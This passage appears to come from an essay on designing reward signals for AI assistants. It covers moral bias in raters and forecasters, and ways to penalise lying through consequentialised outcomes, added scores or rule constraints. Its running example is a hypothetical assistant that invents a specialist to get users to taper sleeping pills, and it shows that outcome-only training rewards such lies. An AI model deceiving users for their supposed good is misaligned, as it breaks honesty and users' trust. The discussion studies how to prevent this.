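The same pattern appeared in an imaginary case where a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Compared with other participants, those who thought it wrong to push him thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more pain.

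These correlations could arise innocently, because factual beliefs shape moral views. For example, people may condemn the death penalty because they believe it doesn't work. To test whether moral views also shape factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay for or against the death penalty. Both essays discussed only whether executions are right or wrong in themselves, not their good or bad effects. The essays changed readers' moral views, as intended, and also their factual beliefs. People who read the essay against the death penalty became more inclined to think that executions kill innocent people and fail to prevent crime.

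The experiment shows that values can influence factual beliefs, although it doesn't rule out influence in the other direction. Participants also answered the same questions before and after reading, so some may have changed their factual answers to look consistent. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Moral values affected factual beliefs there too, and the effect depended on people's existing political leanings. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so, which suggests that moral convictions influence beliefs in a way that money does not.

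Liu and colleagues argue that people adjust their beliefs about the facts because moral conflict is uncomfortable and gut feelings are hard to change. Runagall-McNaull, Kashima and Laham (2024), in *A coherence-based approach to moral trade-offs*, likewise found that people re-evaluated their beliefs and attitudes as they made a moral trade-off, even though they had started with similar views. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, call the habit of building factual-sounding justifications for moral views "factualization".

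Moral views affect judgements about causes and intentions too. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people read about a young man who had a traffic accident while hurrying home to hide something from his parents. They considered him more responsible for causing the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding their anniversary present. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people were more likely to say that someone had caused a side effect intentionally if it was harmful than if it was beneficial. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to a wish to blame. Alternatively, "intentionally" may be partly an evaluative word, in which case people are using it correctly and their factual beliefs have not changed.

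### Why this supports the split, and what it makes harder

Raters' tendency to mix facts with values in this way is a reason to use a separate forecaster. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of success, where success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. A rater thinks the policy is wrong in itself and would take 0.2 off its score. On reflection, the rater would score it 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. But if the rater's disapproval also lowers their estimate of success to 30%, they will score it 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The moral objection has then lowered the score by 0.5 instead of 0.2. A forecaster that supplies the 60% estimate removes the extra 0.3 reduction.

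Asking raters to be more objective may not make them so. According to *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence doesn't support, such as a belief in a friend's innocence. Raters who think this way would not see their optimism about a friend, or their pessimism about a policy, as a mistake to correct. Liu and Ditto conclude that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*.

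Raters' values can also shape their beliefs about the facts even after forecasts are separated from value judgements. If a description states that a rent cap kept 2,000 families in their homes, a rater who opposes rent caps may assume that the figure is exaggerated, or imagine that the families' buildings are falling apart. Developers can reduce this effect by describing the families' situation without naming the policy that led to it. They can also ask raters afterwards what they believed about the outcome. If opponents and supporters of rent caps read the same description but recall different facts, their ratings don't differ only because of their values.

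Forecasters may acquire the same habit, because language models learn from text by people who have it. If opponents of the death penalty usually write that it fails to deter crime, a model could learn to predict failure whenever a question is worded disapprovingly. The political leaning that Canavan and colleagues' methods picked up and the overreactions in the Freeciv tests both suggest this, but neither result directly measures whether moral language shifts a forecast.

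To measure that, developers can describe the same rent cap in approving words, such as "protecting families from greedy landlords", and in hostile ones, such as "seizing control of private property", and ask the forecaster how many new flats builders will complete within five years. Because the developers choose the wording at random, it contains no information about the city, and an unbiased forecaster should give the same answer each time. If the answers are 9,000 and 6,000, the tone of the question caused the difference of 3,000 flats.

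Rewriting every question in neutral language before it reaches the forecaster would remove this error. It would not help if the forecaster is biased against rent caps themselves, since the term "rent cap" alone could then lower the forecast. To find that kind of bias, developers have to compare forecasts with real results. They have to do this separately for policies the left tends to favour and policies the right tends to favour, because a forecaster that is too optimistic about one group and too pessimistic about the other can have an average error of zero.

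## Moral judgements about acts rather than outcomes

Split feedback scores an answer only by its consequences, but people also object to some acts whatever the results. Suppose two people ask an assistant how to come off their sleeping pills. It truthfully tells one that stopping suddenly often causes withdrawal symptoms. It tells the other that a specialist has read their medical file and recommends tapering, although no such specialist exists. Both taper, both sleep well after three months, and the second never discovers the lie. An outcome value model has to give both answers the same score because the two outcomes have the same description, but most people would say the assistant wronged the second user.

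### What outcome ratings leave out

People also judge broken promises and unfair procedures this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, common-sense morality holds that breaking a promise is wrong even when breaking it would do as much good as keeping it. Similarly, it is fair for a city to assign its last subsidised flat by lottery but unfair for an official to give it away as a favour, even if the same family gets it.

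People also object to using someone as a means. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore imagines giving Juan a severe headache against his will to spare several others a mild one. Juan can reasonably refuse because none of the others would suffer as much as he would. Adding up the mild headaches doesn't change this, since nobody experiences the total.

Moral judgements can also depend on intentions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) compares someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with someone who donates to look good. The donations have the same effect, but only the first donor responds to the situation in a fitting way. The paper also points out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, while "right" and "wrong" do not. A score between 0 and 1 therefore suits outcomes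 better than acts.

### Putting the act into the outcome

One reply is to describe the outcome more fully. In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) suggests counting whatever a moral theory objects to in an act as one of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". Philosophers call this consequentialising a theory. An outcome in this sense covers everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including the act itself. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore argues that any plausible moral theory can be recast this way.

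Philosophers recast moral theories in this way for different reasons. Some find compelling the idea that people may always bring about the best outcome, but don't accept that killing an innocent person is fine whenever it produces slightly more happiness. Others do it for convenience. Seth Lazar recasts his own theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when the facts are uncertain. Developers would also do it for convenience, because training needs scores that a program can average.

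The change looks easy to make in split feedback. The description of the second user's three months would now include the line "the assistant lied about a specialist", and raters would presumably give it a lower rating.

Absolute rules are harder to include. Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that a complete ban on lying becomes an infinite disvalue that each person puts on their own lies. An infinite penalty doesn't work in an expected value, because if every answer has even a one-in-a-million chance of containing a lie, every answer scores minus infinity and the policy learns nothing. A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* suggests banning acts that the speaker believes are too likely to be lies, but someone would then have to set the threshold.

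Critics also think that consequentialising gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking it was wrong. If he was right, a rater who takes points off for "the assistant lied" is still judging the act, even if the developer has labelled it a judgement about outcomes.

### Brown's limits

*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right exactly when no available outcome is better than the act's own, according to a single ranking that is the same for everyone. The paper shows that some moral views do not fit this definition.

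A rule might forbid lying even to prevent several lies by other people. Under that rule, Abe may not lie even if lying is the only way he can stop Bert and Carl from lying.

| Outcome | Abe's lies | Bert's lies | Carl's lies | What the rule requires if Abe is choosing | What the rule requires if Bert is choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | Avoid P | Choose P |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | Choose Q | Avoid Q |

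No single ranking of outcomes can lead both Abe and Bert to do the right thing by picking the better outcome, because Abe needs Q to rank above P and Bert needs P to rank above Q. Ranking outcomes by the number of lies puts P first, since one lie is better than two, so Abe would lie if he picked the better outcome. Giving each lie more weight doesn't help, because two lies are still twice as bad as one.

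The argument assumes that Abe and Bert could face the same pair of outcomes. Brown concedes that this may be unrealistic, and that consequentialists could also save their project by ruling it out.

The usual response is to give each person their own ranking. Abe has a special responsibility for what he says, so he ranks Q first, and Bert ranks P first for the same reason. Brown replies that there is then no single thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise. But Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that rules of this kind don't have to give different people different aims. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, defends a consequentialism with shared values that still allows such rules. Portmore discusses a proposal to treat a wrong done to prevent other wrongs as especially bad, but rejects it as implausible.

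Developers can largely avoid this dispute, because they are training one assistant and can give it its own ranking. But they have to be careful about which lies they count. If the description includes the number of lies told by anyone, training rewards the assistant for telling a user one lie that stops him from telling his doctor two. If it includes the number of lies the assistant told over three months, training rewards one lie today that prevents two next week. To train the assistant not to lie even for these purposes, developers need the description to include whether this particular answer is a lie.

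Brown identifies two other kinds of theory that resist consequentialising. One allows moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, whereas a ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top. The other makes an option's rightness depend on what else is available. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best option would. An option worth 80 is then right alongside options worth 100 and 60, but wrong alongside options worth 100 and 120. No single ranking fits both cases, because the options worth 80 and 100 must rank equally in the first, where both are right, but the one worth 100 must rank higher in the second, where it is right and the one worth 80 is wrong.

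### Three ways to combine acts and outcomes

Knoks and Slavkovik observe that reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat morality as one more goal, either with its own reward or as part of an overall reward. In split feedback, developers could include the act in the description of the outcome, or score the act separately and add that score to the outcome's. They could also set rules about acts and choose the answer with the best predicted outcome among those that break no rule.

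To compare these arrangements, suppose the assistant considers three answers for someone who wants to stop their sleeping pills at once: a clear and truthful warning, a truthful but vague suggestion to see a doctor, and the lie about a specialist. The forecaster expects 70% of users to taper after the warning, 50% after the vague answer and 95% after the lie. Everyone else stops at once. Tapering is worth 0.74 and stopping 0.42, as before, so the warning scores

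0.70 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.42 ≈ 0.64

The raters in this invented example take 0.10 off for the lie when they judge it by itself. They take off only 0.05 when they also see that the user slept well afterwards.

| Arrangement | Warning | Vague answer | Lie | What people must judge directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.64 | 0.58 | **0.72** | How good each outcome is |
| Act described within the outcome | 0.64 | 0.58 | **0.65** | How good each outcome is, given how it came about |
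| Separate scores, added | **0.64** | 0.58 | 0.62 | How good each outcome is, and how much better an outcome must be to make up for a lie |
| Rules as limits | **0.64** | 0.58 | Not allowed | How good each outcome is, which acts to forbid, and whether an answer breaks a rule |

**Describing the act within the outcome** needs the fewest changes to the training loop and lets raters treat a lie that led to disaster differently from a harmless one. But good results can lead raters to judge the act less harshly, which is why they still prefer the lie in this example. Because "lied" both describes and judges an act, the description should give the assistant's words next to the facts and let the raters decide whether they were a lie.

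**Adding separate scores** prevents good results from softening the judgement, because the people who judge the act never see the results. But they have to rate the lie on the same scale as sleep and withdrawal, which people may find strange. A large enough difference in outcomes can also outweigh any fixed penalty for lying. If only 60% of users heeded the warning, the warning's score would fall to 0.61, below the lie's 0.62.

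Such trade-offs are sometimes right. Portmore thinks that people should weigh their duty not to break a promise against their other aims, and that someone may break a promise to help a friend move house if doing so would save another person from losing a limb. But a policy trained on a sum learns to find the cases where lying raises the total. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary honesty, in which "an honest agent does not calculate when honesty pays".

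**Using rules as limits** follows the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of side constraints, which restrict what people may do in pursuit of any goal. In this arrangement, developers choose the answer a that maximises

Σ p(o | a) × u(o), provided that the chance that a breaks a rule is at most t

where t is a small tolerance, such as 1%. The warning wins, and would still win if the lie persuaded everyone.

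*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) presents a training method of this kind. Its example is a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take their medicine, help them shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed captures the robot's task, but the quickest order may be unacceptable. Breakfast should usually follow the shower, medicine should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas think it would be hard to design one reward that balances all this, so they write the norms in formal logic and search for the policy with the highest reward among those that obey them. They prove that the method reaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, though a better one may exist. They tested it only on sample problems.

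There is also a mathematical reason to keep rules separate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal* (2024) describes a proof that, in some cases, a reward combined with constraints can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable policies when no single reward of the usual kind can.

Limiting the chance of a lie to 1% per answer still allows up to one lie in a hundred answers. Makarova and Abbas admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, and note that engineers often derive them from component failure rates. For lies, someone has to choose the threshold on moral grounds.

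Rules also need exceptions. Portmore discusses a rule that allows an act that might kill an innocent person only if it saves at least 1,000 lives per expected death. Under this rule, a 50% chance of killing someone would be allowed to save 500 people but not 499. He argues that once rules become this detailed, weighing the aims behind them is simpler.

Sometimes every possible answer breaks a rule, which is a practical case of Brown's moral dilemma. For example, the assistant may have promised one user that it would keep a secret and promised another that it would tell them everything it knows. Developers then need either a fallback, such as declining to answer, or an order of priority among the rules.

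In all three arrangements, someone has to look at the answer itself. This brings back part of ordinary RLHF, but the rater answers a much narrower question. A rater who checks whether an answer invents a specialist doesn't have to forecast anyone's withdrawal symptoms. The rater does need to know the facts. Even then, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, which is hard to establish for an AI model. Developers could more easily forbid claims the assistant has no evidence for than forbid lies. They could also use different people to judge acts and rate outcomes, so that a persuasive answer can't affect both scores.

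### The case against judging acts at all

A strict consequentialist would drop the act scores. On this view, people who object to the lie about the specialist are probably thinking of consequences that the description omits, since users who discover such lies stop believing good advice. If one user in five found out and lost 0.5 of value, the expected loss of 0.10 would outweigh the lie's advantage of 0.08. The consequentialist would therefore improve the forecast, and would hold that nobody has reason to mind the lie if it has no further effects.

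*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* presents a more direct argument against rules that hold whatever the consequences. Suppose an agent can prevent five murders only by killing one innocent person, and a rule forbids this. If bystanders should want the agent to obey the rule, they must prefer the five murders to the one killing that prevents them. But if the agent kills the person anyway, everyone should strongly hope that the five are saved, since the alternative is five more deaths for nothing. The argument then runs:

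1. Five murders are better than a killing that saves the five.
2. A killing that saves the five is better than a killing that fails to save them, by much more than the badness of one murder.
3. A killing that fails to save them is no worse than six ordinary murders.
4. Five murders are therefore better than six by much more than the badness of one murder.

The last line is false, because five murders and six differ by one. The essay concludes that if such rules exist, they apply only to the person acting, and everyone else should hope that person breaks them when doing so would help.

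Developers may not be bystanders of this kind, though both they and users might seem to have every reason to want an assistant that lies when lying helps. A company that trains its assistant to lie to customers is arguably deceiving them itself, so a rule that applies only to the person acting would still apply to the company. People who reject the essay's conclusion could also deny the second step and hold that a rescue achieved by killing someone is worth less than other rescues.

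Even the essay recommends keeping rules in practice, because people who calculate when to violate someone's rights often get it wrong. This reason is even stronger in training, because the optimiser's curse means a policy will tend to learn the lies whose benefits the forecaster overestimates. A firm limit on lying protects against that error even if lying is bad only because of its effects.

A consequentialist would relax the limit on lying as forecasts improved, while someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself would keep it even with a perfect forecaster. More accurate forecasts can't settle that disagreement, so developers would have to ask people directly whether they want an assistant that would lie to them for their own good.
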